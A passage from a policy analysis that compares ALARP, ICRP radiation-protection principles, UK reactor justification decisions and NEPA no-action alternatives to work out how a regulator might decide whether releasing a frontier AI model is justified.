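Negligence law can also consider an activity's benefits to other people, which ALARP leaves out. Section 1 of the Compensation Act 2006 gives courts in England and Wales a statutory basis for considering whether the defendant's activity is "desirable", according to LawTeacher, a website for law students. A developer sued for releasing a medical model could point to the patients the model had helped. Treating stopping as a possible precaution is therefore safer in negligence than under ALARP, because the court can consider what other people would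 lose if the activity stopped.

### Statutory duties that make stopping necessary

Parliament can impose a safety duty that leaves no room for weighing the risk against the burden of preventing it. In *John Summers & Sons Ld. v. Frost* (1955), the House of Lords enforced the duty to fence dangerous machinery under the Factories Act 1937, even though a fully fenced grindstone would have been unusable. Because that duty was absolute, the case does not show that a "reasonably practicable" duty can have the same effect.

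Elliott and Appleby also quote two less specific judgments about that phrase. In *Marshall v Gotham*, Lord Reid said that an employer must take a practicable precaution unless doing so would be unreasonable in all the circumstances. In 2011, the Court of Appeal listed the "implications" of suggested ways of avoiding an injury among the matters to consider. Both statements are broad enough to cover stopping the activity, but neither mentions it.

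Even if a court accepted that a company should have stopped, the failure to stop might not be a crime. Elliott and Appleby argue that a conviction should require a more serious lapse than a claim for compensation. They suggest courts could value each prevented death at about £1.5 million in civil cases and £0.5 million in criminal ones. If stopping cost £1 million for each death it prevented, a company that carried on would owe compensation but would not have committed an offence. They are proposing a change to the test, and HSE's requirement of gross disproportion is much stricter.

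### The essence of an AI developer

If an AI standard adopted HSE's exception for the essence of a business, someone would have to decide what the essence of an AI developer's business is. It could be producing the particular model, developing ever stronger models, or providing useful AI services.

Suppose a developer's new model would earn £60 million a year more than its old one and add £10 million a year of risk, even with the best available safeguards. Retraining the new model by a safer method would halve both figures. Retraining would therefore cost £30 million a year and remove £5 million of risk, while keeping the old model would cost £60 million and remove £10 million. Each option costs six times the risk it removes, so with a disproportion factor of 10 the developer could reject neither on grounds of cost. HSE wants the option with the lowest remaining risk, which is keeping the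 old model, so only the exception could limit what the developer must do.

| Essence of the business | What the exception protects | Result |
|---|---|---|
| This particular model | The model as designed | Release it with the best available safeguards |
| Ever stronger models | A model of the new strength | Retrain it by the safer method |
| Useful AI services | Some useful model on sale | Shelve it and keep selling the old one |

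The view that the particular model is the essence is hard to defend. OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, stayed in business and released a successor within about two months. If a developer could treat each product as essential, any manufacturer could rule out every safer alternative by describing its product in enough detail. The exception would then apply all the time, although HSE expects it to apply rarely.

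Building ever stronger models is more plausibly the essence of a company's activity, at least if its founders set out to build the most capable AI they could. Such a company could point to HSE's word "ethos". But a company largely chooses its own ethos, and under both Australian guides, the test of what is reasonably practicable is the standard of a reasonable person in the duty-holder's position. It would also be strange if an ambitious developer could lawfully create more risk than a less ambitious one selling the same product. In *Howe*, the court refused to lower the standard of care because of a company's size or finances, and a company's ambitions seem an even worse reason to lower it.

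"Useful AI services" is the best of the three descriptions, because customers mostly pay for help with their work and an existing model can often provide it. Its serious drawback is that an old model is nearly always useful for something, so the exception would almost never protect a new one. Whether the developer could release any improvement would then depend on the ordinary weighing, which leaves out most of what customers would gain from the improvement.

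Describing the service more specifically would help. A company that sells a tool for finding flaws in software needs a model that is good at finding them, even though a hacker could use the same skill. A regulator might have to accept that capability in this product, by analogy with HSE's example of dangerous components. The developer of a general chatbot would find this argument harder to make, because most of its customers don't need that skill. The developer might have to remove or restrict the capability while keeping the rest of the model.

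HSE's exception also has no upper limit on risk. If a standard treated building ever stronger models as the essence of a developer's business, ALARP could require the developer to make each model safer but could never prevent the next one, however dangerous. Preventing that model would require either a limit on tolerable risk or a separate test of whether the activity is justified.

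## Justification, optimisation and dose limits in radiation protection

Virtually all national rules on radiation follow the recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent charity. The ICRP recommends three principles. Justification is a test of whether an activity is worth having, and it is separate from the limit on individual risk. Optimisation means keeping exposure from a justified activity as low as reasonably achievable (ALARA). Dose limits cap the radiation that any one person may receive.

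### How the principles developed

Until the 1950s, people in the field tended to treat staying within the dose limits as good enough. They knew of the advice to keep exposure as low as possible, but few deliberately applied it. Staying within the limits is not enough, because ICRP assumes that the risk of cancer rises in proportion to the dose, with no safe threshold. A worker just below the limit still bears some risk, and the employer can always reduce it by spending more. The limit alone does not determine how much the employer should spend, or whether the work is worth any risk.

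ICRP's *Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (1977) set out the three principles together and called for every source of radiation to be justified in comparison with any available alternative. ICRP's *1990 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (1991) dropped that comparison. It described a decision-maker who lists the options that do more good than harm and then picks the best, but it used "justification" only for drawing up the list. ICRP explained that finding the best option is usually beyond a radiation protection agency. A practice can therefore be justified even if a better alternative exists.

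In 2007, ICRP extended justification to any decision that changes people's exposure. ICRPaedia's glossary entry *Principle of justification* (2019) includes decisions to reduce or remove exposure, so stopping a practice must also do more good than harm. By that standard, company A in the earlier example should continue its activity, which did £130 million more good than harm, even though ALARP required it to stop.

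### What each principle compares

Justifying a practice means comparing it with not carrying it out. ICRP counts all the costs, risks and benefits of the activity, and accepts that radiation may be a small part of the total. Governments or national authorities usually decide whether a practice is justified. *Fundamental Safety Principles* (2006), from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), gives the example of a state deciding to start a nuclear power programme. In medicine, doctors judge whether a procedure is justified in general and then whether it is justified for each patient.

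A new practice that fails the test should not begin. If new evidence counts against an existing practice, ICRP says the authorities should consider withdrawing it, but warns that the radiation sources may remain afterwards.

European law states the test more narrowly than ICRP does. Article 5 of the 2013 Euratom directive compares the benefit of a practice with "the health detriment that it may cause". Company B, the earlier example that did £70 million more harm than good, had £350 million of benefits, a £20 million risk to health and £400 million of other harm. Read literally, Article 5 would let it continue, because only the health risk counts against the benefits. Under ICRP's wording, the other harm counts too, so it would fail. A court might avoid this difference by subtracting the other harm from the benefit, but anyone copying the test for AI should choose the wording carefully.

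Optimisation compares ways of protecting people within a practice that an authority has already justified. Designers and operators do most of this work, and regulators check it. According to ICRP, designers and operators can stop when the next improvement would take resources "seriously out of line" with the reduction in harm. The best option is not necessarily the one with the lowest dose. IAEA adds that safety measures should not unduly limit the use of a facility. An operator that fails to optimise protection must improve it, and may have to wait for the regulator's approval before opening, but the practice itself remains justified.

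A dose limit caps one person's total dose from all regulated sources. ICRP recommends a limit of 20 millisieverts a year for workers, averaged over five years, and 1 millisievert a year for members of the public. The sievert is a unit of radiation dose weighted by the biological harm the radiation does. The limits do not apply to patients, who receive the benefit of the exposure as well as the harm.

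Regulators set legal dose limits, and an operator may not plan to exceed them however much society would gain. Guidance for England, *Radiological protection of people and the environment*, rules out any option that would exceed a limit in normal operation. Because several sources can expose the same person, regulators also set lower "dose constraints" for each source. In England, the constraint on public exposure from a new source is 0.3 millisieverts a year.

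### A worked example

ICRP expressed the net benefit of a practice, B, as

B = V − (P + X + Y)

where V is the gross benefit, P is the cost of production without protection, X is the cost of protection and Y is the cost of the remaining radiation harm.

Suppose a company wants to sterilise surgical instruments with gamma rays. The gross benefit is £500,000 a year and production costs are £300,000. The company employs 55 people, and the five who maintain the machinery each receive ten times the dose of each of the other 50. ICRP estimates that each sievert gives a worker a 4% chance of fatal cancer. If a life is worth £2 million, as in the earlier example, each sievert of the staff's combined dose costs £80,000. The company can choose among the three designs in the table, where the figures are invented and are in thousands of pounds a year unless marked otherwise.

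| | Basic shielding | Thicker shielding | Remote handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of protection (X) | 10 | 30 | 100 |
| Combined dose (sieverts) | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Cost of radiation harm (Y) | 80 | 32 | 8 |
| X + Y | 90 | 62 | 108 |
| Net benefit (B) | 110 | 138 | 92 |
| Dose to each maintenance worker (millisieverts) | 100 | 40 | 10 |

Thicker shielding has the lowest combined cost of protection and harm, so it is the optimum. It also has a positive net benefit, so the practice is justified. But it gives each maintenance worker twice the dose limit. If nobody else can do their job, the company must pay for remote handling, which still leaves a net benefit of £92,000. In practice, a dose constraint would rule out both designs other than remote handling before the comparison.

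ALARP might require remote handling even without a dose limit. Remote handling costs £70,000 more than thicker shielding and prevents £24,000 more harm, so the extra cost is 2.9 times the extra benefit. The extra spending is not worthwhile under ICRP's formula, which gives safety no extra weight. ALARP would require it if Locke's upper factor of three for workers applied, because the extra cost is less than three times the benefit.

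### Why the principles are separate

Now suppose sterilising the instruments with gamma rays brings a gross benefit of only £300,000, just enough to cover production. Every design then has a negative net benefit, but thicker shielding still has the lowest combined cost of protection and harm. Because the choice of shielding depends only on those two costs and not on the gross benefit, optimisation cannot show that a practice is worth having.

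Justification also cannot show which design to choose, since all three pass at the original benefit. The design with the best total would expose five people to twice the dose limit for everyone else's sake. The IAEA accepts that justification and optimisation together cannot guarantee that nobody bears an unacceptable risk, so dose limits are needed as well.

The principles still affect one another. If the gross benefit were £400,000, the plant would gain £38,000 a year with thicker shielding but lose £8,000 with remote handling. Only remote handling keeps doses within the limit, so the authority should refuse the practice, but it could not know this without working out the protection first. In 1977, ICRP wanted decision-makers to compare practices after optimising each one. That is a sensible baseline for AI too, because it compares having no model with having one under good safeguards.

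### Criticisms of justification

One criticism is that justification rarely stops anything, because the test requires only a positive net benefit, and a company or minister who wants a project can usually find enough benefits to pass. But a test can work without many refusals if it deters people from proposing bad projects. ICRP presumes some uses to be unjustified, such as adding radioactive material to toys, so a manufacturer has little reason to apply for approval. The amount of deterrence is hard to know because nobody records the projects that companies never propose.

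Another criticism is that justification presents a political judgement as a technical one. In the sterilisation example, halving the estimated benefit reverses the decision without any new fact about radiation. The IAEA itself describes "good" and "harm" as subjective. Fielder and Bryant's *Radiation Protection and Climate Ethics, and the Case for New Nuclear Build* reports that the UK's energy department acted as the justifying authority for new nuclear power in 2010, and counted security of supply and lower carbon emissions among the benefits. The department was also responsible for energy policy.

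This is a good objection to treating the formula as a neutral calculation, but a weaker one to the principle itself, because ICRP openly leaves these decisions to governments and expects public consultation to inform many of them. ALARP also involves a political choice, which is to leave the public's benefits out of the weighing.

The most important criticism for AI is that justification and optimisation can become indistinguishable. ICRP prefers to control radiation at its source and says that "in the extreme case" this may mean not using the source. Avoidance and shielding then differ only in degree. ICRP (1983) also recognises that better protection sometimes changes the gross benefit of a practice. Optimisation must then maximise the practice's net benefit, not just minimise the cost of protection and harm.

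Once that is allowed, "do not build the plant" can be a fourth design, with no costs, no harm and a net benefit of zero. It is the best option exactly when the other three designs all have a negative net benefit, which is also when building the plant is not justified. The same calculation therefore covers both justification and optimisation.

Justification and optimisation merge, however, only if whoever does the calculation counts everyone's benefits and harms. An ALARP assessment does not include them all, which is why adding "stop" to its list of measures gave odd results for companies A and B. The case for keeping justification separate is therefore mainly about who decides. A government can weigh the value of electricity or surgery to the whole country, while an operator and its inspector know more about shielding.

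### Recent challenges to ALARA

Nuclear Engineering International reports that President Trump ordered the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider ALARA and the assumption that no dose is safe. In a July 2025 paper from Idaho National Laboratory, the laboratory's director, Wagner, and his co-authors propose keeping the American limit for workers, 50 millisieverts a year, and abolishing every ALARA requirement below it. They suggest considering a limit of 100 millisieverts later. They complain that ALARA has been "overly effective", because 58% of the workers monitored at commercial light-water reactors in 2022 had no measurable dose.

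Under a limit of 100 millisieverts and no ALARA duty, the sterilisation company could choose basic shielding. This would save £20,000 a year compared with thicker shielding but cause £48,000 more harm, if ICRP is right about low doses. Wagner and his co-authors dispute ICRP's view, arguing that studies show no statistically significant harm from doses below 100 millisieverts received slowly. If there were no harm at all at those doses, basic shielding would be the best design. ICRP and the UK still support the no-threshold assumption as the best available tool for protecting the public.

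The British nuclear regulatory taskforce makes a more modest challenge. It would keep the principle but objects that it sometimes works as a "ratchet", requiring ever lower risks for negligible benefit. It wants to replace gross disproportion and have regulators treat risks that are already broadly acceptable as meeting both ALARP and ALARA, unless there are compelling reasons not to.

Fielder and Bryant, one of whom works for the nuclear operator EDF Energy, give an extreme example of the critics' concern. They question whether it would be right to spend £100 million to cut the annual dose from a power station's routine discharges from 2 microsieverts (millionths of a sievert) to 0.2. ICRP puts the general public's risk of fatal cancer at 5% per sievert. Even if a million people benefited from the reduction every year for 60 years, it would be worth only about £11 million at £2 million a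 life. The operator would probably save more lives by spending the money on safer construction work, the alternative they suggest.

These challenges could affect the results of justification, because a lower estimate of radiation harm makes any practice easier to justify, but none is aimed at the principle itself. The British taskforce comes closest. It wants the government to consider society's demand for nuclear power when deciding what risk is tolerable, and criticises the industry for neglecting the risks of inaction. Both points concern the benefits of going ahead, which justification already takes into account.

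### What the split would mean for AI

Applying the justification principle to a frontier model would require a public authority to decide whether the world would be better off with the model than without it. The authority would weigh the benefits to patients, students and businesses, as well as the developer's profit, against harms that include stolen money as well as injuries.

The authority would also have to define the practice. A reactor design counts as one practice, so a second power station of the same design does not need a fresh justification. For AI, the practice might be a class of models, such as general-purpose models that can break into well-defended computer systems unaided. The first model in the class would need justification, and later ones would need only optimisation unless new evidence prompted a review. A single approval could cover every future model if the class were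 as broad as "AI services", but the authority would have to repeat the work for every update if the class were a single model.

If an AI standard copied ICRP's test exactly, a new model could pass even though it was worse than the one it replaced. Suppose the old model brings £95 million of benefits and £10 million of harm, and the new one brings £100 million and £30 million. The new model does £70 million more good than harm, so it passes if the authority looks at it alone. But the old model does £85 million more good than harm, so replacing it would make society £15 million worse off. ICRP recognises that the net benefit of the change is what matters when one practice replaces another, but leaves that comparison outside justification. An AI standard should include the comparison in its justification test.

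Optimisation would then concern how to train and offer a justified model, including how much monitoring to use, which users to admit and when further safeguards would be too burdensome for the risk they remove. Restricting access also reduces the model's benefits, so the developer would need to use ICRP's broader calculation of net benefit. Whether to withhold the model from everyone would again be a question of justification.

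A dose limit is harder to apply to frontier AI. Its closest equivalent would be a cap on the risk that any one person bears from all frontier models together. If ten developers exposed the same people to risk, each could use only part of the allowance, so a public body would have to divide it among them. A capability threshold for a single model works more like a dose constraint, because it applies to one source at a time.

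Another difficulty is that nobody can directly measure a person's chance of dying in an attack that a model makes possible, whereas an employer can measure a worker's dose. Radiation protection has the same problem with accidents. ICRP would ideally add risk limits for them, but notes that regulators can only infer the probabilities from imagined future scenarios.

Even a well-measured limit on individual risk would not cover all the danger from AI. At ICRP's estimate of 5% per sievert, a year at the public dose limit carries about a 1-in-20,000 chance of a fatal cancer. If AI exposed all 8 billion people to that much risk each year, the expected number of deaths would be 400,000 a year. A 1-in-20,000 chance each year that everyone dies at once would give each person the same risk, so an individual limit would allow both. An AI standard would also need a limit on the chance of a catastrophe.

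## How justification is decided for reactors and radioactive consumer products

The UK applies the justification test through the Justification of Practices Involving Ionising Radiation Regulations 2004. Nobody may introduce a new "class or type of practice" until a Justifying Authority has approved it. For nuclear power, that authority is now the environment secretary. The latest design to go through this process is Rolls-Royce's small modular reactor, a standardised power station meant to be built many times. The Nuclear Industry Association, a trade body, applied for approval in July 2024, and the minister granted it in March 2026.

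### From application to Parliament

The applicant describes the technology and assesses its benefits and drawbacks. As Fingleton notes, official guidance advises applying as early as practicable and "before significant expenditure has been made". The minister then decides how broad the practice is and whether it is new. It is new if nobody carried out that kind of practice in the UK before 6 February 2018 and no earlier decision covers it.

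In this case the "class" is a single design. In the UK government's *The Secretary of State’s decision as Justifying Authority on the Regulatory Justification*, the minister treats it as a new practice because no small modular reactor operates in the UK and the design differs from the larger reactors that ministers have already approved. About a fifth of respondents to a public consultation thought the practice was not new. Their view had some merit, because the reactor uses the same fuel and the same kind of cooling circuits as the large ones.

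The consultation ran for eight weeks in late 2025 and drew 50 responses, 40 of them from individuals. The government asked whether the practice was new, whether the definition was suitable and whether the application contained enough information. It did not ask whether the benefits outweighed the harm. It had expected to raise that question in a second consultation on its proposed decision, but dropped the plan because it considered the evidence too clear to justify the expense. Although the Regulations did not require a second consultation, without one the public commented mainly on whether the minister could weigh the benefits against the harm, and had no formal chance to respond to the result.

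The minister also takes advice from the nuclear, health, food and environmental regulators. Her decision applies throughout the UK, although the Scottish Government opposes new nuclear power stations that use current fission technology.

Ministers used the same Regulations in 2010 to approve the EPR, the large reactor now under construction at Hinkley Point C, for much the same reasons. The energy department made that decision, but the environment secretary took over such decisions in 2020.

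The minister's approval has no legal effect until both Houses of Parliament pass secondary legislation, according to the UK government's *Nuclear justification approved for Rolls-Royce Small Modular Reactor* (2026). The government put the regulations before the Lords in June 2026, and a Lords committee debated them on 7 July. Hansard's *Justification Decision (Generation of Power by the RR SMR) Regulations 2026* (2026) records only three speakers, all in favour. The government's spokeswoman stressed that the decision does not authorise anyone to build or operate a reactor.

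### What the minister weighed

The justification decision compares the benefits of a practice with its harm to health and "any other potential detriments", including damage to wildlife, terrorism and the spread of nuclear weapons. Britain therefore does not follow the narrow reading of European law, under which only harm to health counts against a practice.

The government gave figures for some of these matters and left others open.

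| Matter | Figure in the decision | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon emissions | 5.1 to 6.4 grams per kilowatt-hour for nuclear power in general | How much more the smaller reactor would emit |
| Electricity | Up to 1.5 gigawatts from the first project, enough for up to 3 million homes | The price of the electricity |
| Public radiation dose | Below 0.3 millisieverts a year for the most exposed people | The final dose, once the design is complete |
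| Spent fuel | About ten tonnes every 18 months | The total volume that will need deep burial |
| Severe accident | Tens of billions of pounds | The probability, which the government calls low |

The minister described each benefit as significant and each detriment as limited or acceptable, then concluded that the benefits were greater. She never converted the figures into a common unit or calculated a net benefit, which ICRP's formula would require.

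A minister could probably reach the right answer about a reactor without knowing the probability of a severe accident. Suppose such an accident would cost £50 billion. If its probability is one in a million each year, the expected cost is £50,000 a year. If the probability is one in 10,000, the expected cost is £5 million a year. A 470-megawatt reactor that runs nine-tenths of the time produces about 3.7 million megawatt-hours a year, worth about £260 million at an assumed price of £70 per megawatt-hour. Even the higher expected cost is only about 2% of that. A similar judgement about a frontier model would be much less reliable, because the answer could depend on which estimate of catastrophic risk the decision-maker used.

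The missing price is a bigger gap. The £260 million is the value of the electricity before subtracting the cost of building and running the plant, and the practice has a net benefit only if the value exceeds that cost. In the Lords, Lord Roborough asked how the cost of the electricity would compare with other sources. The minister answered that the justification process does not determine cost-effectiveness, which the government considers separately in its energy policy. But she also said the social and economic benefits outweighed the public money involved. It is hard to see how anyone could be confident of that without a rough idea of the price.

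Several people objected that the UK has no deep disposal site for the most dangerous waste. The government accepted this and acknowledged that it could not assess in detail how much space the reactor's waste would need. It relied on evidence that operators can store spent fuel safely for several decades, and on its policy of eventually building a disposal site. So the minister approved the practice before one of its main safeguards existed. An AI developer might ask for similar treatment, promising to finish its safeguards after release. The nuclear case supports that request only if the developer has an interim measure as well proven as a spent-fuel store.

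### How the minister treated the alternatives

The government compared the reactor's carbon emissions with those of other power sources. It found that nuclear power's lifetime emissions are about the same as those of renewable energy, much lower than those of fossil fuels, and lower than those expected even from gas plants with carbon capture.

The small reactor did slightly worse than large ones in several ways. It will probably emit more carbon and produce more high-level waste per unit of electricity, and it may also produce more intermediate-level waste. But its cooling water contains no boron, so it creates less tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that power stations routinely discharge.

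The minister treated each shortcoming as acceptable or too small to matter. She did not consider whether the UK would do better to build another large reactor, and ICRP's test does not require her to.

In the Lords, Baroness Grender raised the related worry that small reactors would take money and political attention from renewable energy and storage. The minister replied that renewables remained a priority and the country needed a mix of sources. Her reply may be right, but it was based on energy policy, not the justification test. If a regulator applied the test to AI in the same way, a developer would not have to show that its model was the best use of the money.

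### What the minister left to later regulators

A company that wants to build the reactor still needs a nuclear site licence, environmental permits and planning consent. The minister left the effects on local wildlife, cooling water and flood risk to those later stages because they depend on the site. Regulators will also decide how far the operator must reduce radiation doses and discharges, by applying the "best available techniques" and ALARP tests.

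The approval depends on this later work. The government expected very little harm to health because of the reactor's safety features and the strength of the regulators who will oversee it. ONR, for instance, must be satisfied with the design's protection against faults before construction can begin. In effect, the minister compared having no reactor with having one under good safeguards, which is the comparison ICRP recommended in 1977.

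An authority that approved frontier models could make the same assumption only if a regulator had comparable powers to enforce the safeguards. Otherwise it would have to judge the safeguards itself or make its approval conditional on them. The Regulations let the minister attach conditions that limit the scope of a decision. An AI authority could similarly approve a model only for selected users and leave general release to a later decision.

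### The Sellafield MOX plant and sunk costs

The Rolls-Royce decision came before anyone had built the reactor. But at Sellafield, in north-west England, British Nuclear Fuels had already built a plant to make mixed-oxide (MOX) fuel from plutonium and uranium when ministers decided in 2001 that making the fuel there was justified. They left the plant's construction cost out of the comparison. Friends of the Earth and Greenpeace challenged the decision, but the Court of Appeal held that ministers could ignore these sunk costs, money the company had already spent and could not recover.

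This makes economic sense when the decision is made. Closing an unused plant does not recover the money spent building it, so only future costs and benefits affect whether opening it is worthwhile. But the same project can fail the test before construction and pass it afterwards.

Suppose a developer wants to train a model at a cost of £500 million. Once released, the model would bring £800 million of benefits, after running costs, and cause £400 million of harm. The figures in the table are in millions of pounds.

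| | Test before training | Test after training |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits of release | 800 | 800 |
| Harm from release | 400 | 400 |
| Training cost still to pay | 500 | 0 |
| Net benefit | −100 | +400 |

The authority should refuse permission before training, because the model would leave society £100 million worse off. If the model has already been trained, the authority should approve its release, because shelving it would lose £400 million of net benefit without recovering any of the training cost.

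In general, if V is the benefit of release, H the harm and T the training cost, the early test requires

V > H + T

and the late test requires only

V > H

A model would fail the first test but pass the second if its benefits exceed its harm by less than the cost of training it. A developer that expects a refusal therefore has a reason to train the model before applying. The higher the training cost, the more models would pass only the second test.

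Making the authority count the training cost after training would remove that incentive, but only by blocking a release that would now do good. It is better to require approval before training and to penalise developers that skip it. Another reason to decide early for AI is that a trained model, unlike an empty plutonium fuel plant, can cause harm before its release if someone steals it or the developer's staff lose control of it.

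The authority knows less when it applies the test early. A reactor's designers can state its fuel and output years before construction, but an AI developer may not know what a model can do until it has trained it. The authority could therefore decide twice, before training and again before release. Suppose tests of the finished model raised the estimate of harm from £400 million to £900 million. Releasing it would then do £100 million more harm than good, so the authority should refuse, even though the developer had already spent £500 million.

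Some pressure to approve remains even when the test comes early. The government awarded Rolls-Royce's project a grant of up to £210 million in 2021, three years before the application. A public body, Great British Energy – Nuclear, later chose the company as its preferred bidder after a two-year competition. In November 2025, while the justification consultation was still open, the government announced that it expected to host the project at Wylfa in Wales. These commitments do not show that the minister reached the wrong answer, but they would have made a refusal embarrassing for the government, and ignoring sunk costs in the calculation does not remove that pressure.

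### Whether the separate step is worth keeping

The nuclear taskforce wants the UK to abolish separate justification decisions for new light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to cool the core and sustain the reaction. According to Fingleton, the process can add up to two years without any apparent benefit, because other regulators later examine the same issues in more detail. ONR advised the environment department to ask Rolls-Royce for information that the company was already providing, or due to provide, for the Generic Design Assessment, in which regulators separately review the design. An application costs the department about £750,000 and the developer up to the same amount. The delay is the more serious complaint, because these costs are small compared with the price of a reactor.

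Fingleton finds it implausible that a project could win planning permission and a site licence and then fail the justification test. The United States, Canada, France and Japan have no separate justification process and treat a design as justified if it meets their licensing and environmental standards. The UK does not treat other technologies this way either. The maker of a new CT scanner has to meet technical and safety standards, but does not have to prove that medical imaging is worthwhile. The practice of justifying each reactor design separately dates from a minister's determination in 2009, and a barrister advised that the law does not require it.

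According to the energy department's guidance, justification and environmental assessments consider some of the same factors, but they do so for different purposes and may give them different weights. The outcome of one should therefore not determine the outcome of the other.

For light-water reactors, Fingleton has the better argument. The government has already decided as national policy that the country needs nuclear power. The Rolls-Royce decision repeatedly cites the design's similarity to existing reactors and leaves most of the differences for regulators to assess later. A broad decision covering all such reactors would lose very little.

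The argument is weaker for a technology whose value is still unsettled. Fingleton's Recommendation 35 has two parts. In the first, the environment secretary would declare all light-water reactors that use low-enriched uranium oxide fuel to be justified, which keeps the test but applies it to a sensible class of reactors. In the second, Parliament would treat any nuclear installation as justified once it had planning permission, a site licence or a pass at the second stage of the Generic Design Assessment. The second part could let an unfamiliar type of reactor through without anyone asking whether its benefits outweigh its harms. Planning permission and site licences also tend to come after the developer has spent a lot of money, so relying on them would bring back the problem of sunk costs.

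The loss from folding justification into licensing depends on what the later regulators may consider. The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) promises legislation to let ONR take account of national security, climate and economic growth. If that legislation passes, the loss would be smaller, because ONR could consider at least some of the benefits when licensing.

The government agreed with the aim of Recommendation 35 but chose a slower route. In March 2026 it promised to work with Great British Energy – Nuclear to submit within six months an application covering all light-water reactors, and to consider changing the law only if simplifying the process did not work. The regulations for Rolls-Royce's reactor apply the existing procedure, unchanged, to one design. The wider reforms have also moved slowly. Wangmo (2026), in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory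 overhaul*, reports that the Centre for British Progress found significant headway on only 10 of the taskforce's 47 recommendations.

### Approvals and refusals

Before the Rolls-Royce decision, Fingleton counted three justified reactor designs: the EPR, the AP1000 and the UK Advanced Boiling Water Reactor. The Rolls-Royce design brings the total to four, and Fingleton mentions no refusals. Some designs have not been approved, however. The minister's 2009 determination concerned four designs, only two of which are among those approved. In March 2024 the trade association also applied for justification of a lead-cooled reactor from newcleo, which has since announced that it will scale back its UK operations.

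This record is too small to show whether the test is demanding. All four approved designs are light-water reactors, a type the government already supported, so ministers may never have considered a reactor that should have failed. The record does show that a justification test can exist for two decades without obstructing a technology the government wants.

### Toys, ornaments and smoke detectors

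The rules on consumer products are much stricter. The 2013 Euratom directive requires member states to prohibit deliberately adding radioactive substances to toys, personal ornaments, food and cosmetics, however small the dose.

An ALARP weighing could allow the bracelet. Suppose it earns its maker £100,000 a year and causes £1,000 of expected harm. The profit is 100 times the harm, which is far above any disproportion factor Locke suggested, so the maker could keep selling it. A simple net-benefit calculation would also allow it, because customers evidently value the bracelet. The prohibition therefore depends on a judgement that decoration is not a good enough reason to expose people to radiation, however much they are willing to pay.

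Ionisation smoke detectors are easier to justify. Each contains a little americium-241, whose radiation lets a small electric current flow through the air in a chamber. Smoke weakens the current, which sets off the alarm. The UK and many other countries accept these detectors because the dose is very small and an early warning of fire can save lives. France does not allow them in homes because optical detectors, which sense smoke with a beam of light, can serve the same purpose without radioactive material.

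The French refusal depends on comparing the product with its alternatives, which British ministers did not do for Rolls-Royce's reactor. An ionisation detector does more good than harm compared with having no detector, but it may do no more good than an optical one. The same reasoning would count against a frontier model if an older, safer model could do its useful work just as well.

A class-wide ban is easiest to write when a product has one narrow purpose. A regulator could ban models built only to make intimate images of people without their consent, and would not need to examine each one. A general-purpose model is harder to classify because it has both harmless and harmful uses.

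## The no-action alternative in environmental impact assessment

The justification test compares an activity with not carrying it out, so applying the test requires working out what would happen without the activity. This is a standard step in environmental impact assessment. Before a public body approves a dam or a railway, an assessor describes what would happen if nobody built it and compares the project with that outcome. Americans call the option of not building the "no-action alternative".

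An environmental impact assessment compares the future with a project to the future without it. *Save the Sound, Inc. v. Federal Aviation Administration* (Katsas, 2026), a federal appeals judgment, gives an example from Tweed New Haven, a small airport in Connecticut. About 350,000 passengers boarded flights there in 2022. The Federal Aviation Administration expected more than 1.2 million in 2031, whether or not the airport lengthened its runway. On that forecast, the longer runway would cause none of the increase, but a comparison of 2031 with 2022 would attribute all of it to the runway.

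### The American statute and its European counterpart

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) of 1970 requires US federal agencies to write a detailed statement before they take, fund or approve a major action that significantly affects the environment. The original Act mentioned only "alternatives to the proposed action", but Congress expanded this in 2023. *Cooperation of agencies; reports; availability of information; recommendations*, the current section of the U.S. Code, requires the statement to cover a reasonable range of alternatives that are technically and economically feasible and meet the proposal's purpose and need. For a no-action alternative, the agency must analyse "any negative environmental impacts of not implementing the proposed agency action".

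Read literally, the Act requires the no-action alternative to meet the purpose of the project, which it almost never can. Congress probably meant to exempt it from this requirement, since otherwise mentioning it would have little point. The Act also refers only to the negative effects of inaction. The harm that inaction avoids appears elsewhere in the environmental impact statement, among the effects of the project, so a careful reader can still make a fair comparison.

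The rules were clearer from 1978, when regulations from the Council on Environmental Quality, which advises the President, required agencies to include the alternative of no action. President Trump revoked the executive order behind those regulations in January 2025, and the council concluded that it might have no authority to bind other agencies without the order. The council's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2025) abolished the regulations from 11 April that year. Its 2026 document of the same title confirmed the decision unchanged after about 108,000 submissions, most of them form letters.

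Many agencies have since issued their own procedures. If an agency's procedures do not mention a no-action alternative, the duty depends on the phrase "in the case of a no action alternative". An agency might read that phrase to mean that the duty applies only if it chooses to include such an alternative.

The EU's directive on environmental impact assessment, as amended in 2014, requires the developer to describe the present state of the environment, which it calls the "baseline scenario". The developer must also outline how the environment would probably change without the project, as far as the developer can assess natural changes with reasonable effort. European law therefore treats the future without the project mainly as background information, while American practice lists it among the options. The reference to natural changes, such as a river silting up, would suit AI badly because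 what happens without a new model depends mostly on what other people do.

### An agency can study no action and reject it

NEPA never requires a US agency to choose no action. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), a case about a ski resort on national forest land, the Supreme Court held that the statute prescribes only a process, so an agency may decide that other values outweigh the environmental costs.

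The U.S. Supreme Court gave agencies still more freedom in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025). The case concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. The federal railway regulator wrote an environmental impact statement of more than 3,600 pages and approved the line in December 2021. An appeals court cancelled the approval because the regulator had not fully analysed the extra drilling and refining that might follow.

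The Supreme Court reversed that decision and told judges to defer to agencies on which alternatives are feasible and how much detail a statement needs. A deficient statement need not invalidate an approval unless there is reason to believe the agency might have refused the project after writing a better statement. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) leaves open whether the Court clarified the old standard or created a new one.

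An agency determined to approve a project now risks little by writing a perfunctory account of the no-action alternative. Before the Court's decision, a weak impact statement could at least delay a project. Construction of the Utah line had not begun by May 2025, more than three years after approval. The Court saw such delays as an abuse and complained that opponents had used NEPA even against wind and solar farms.

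The power to refuse a project also has to come from another law. The Court notes that a company refused permission may argue that the agency's governing statute did not let it consider the environment at all. A no-action requirement for AI would have the same limitation in Britain, where developers need no licence. It could inform the developer and the public, but it would not let a regulator block a release.

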